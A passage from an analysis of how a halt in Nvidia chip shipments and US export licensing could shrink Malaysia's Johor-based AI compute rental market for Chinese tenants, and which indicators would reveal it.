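These outcomes can overlap, and some obvious indicators will be misleading. Malaysia's server imports will fall while Nvidia's halt lasts, even if every Chinese tenant stays. Chip rental prices in Johor could rise or fall, since departing tenants would free up machines while the halt keeps new machines out. Cancelled leases and license decisions will be more informative, though BIS may not publish its decisions and operators have little reason to announce cancellations. Companies that sell shares or borrow publicly will have to disclose more. If DayOne goes ahead with its US listing, its accounts should show whether its largest customer is still paying.

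A smaller rental market is the most likely of these outcomes by February, because it is already happening and requires no new chips or buildings. The market could recover quickly, because the operators still have most of the machines and a few large licenses would bring the tenants back. New Chinese models will provide little evidence of whether the market has shrunk, since a model released in February will probably have finished most of its training before the deadline, on chips its developer could still rent.
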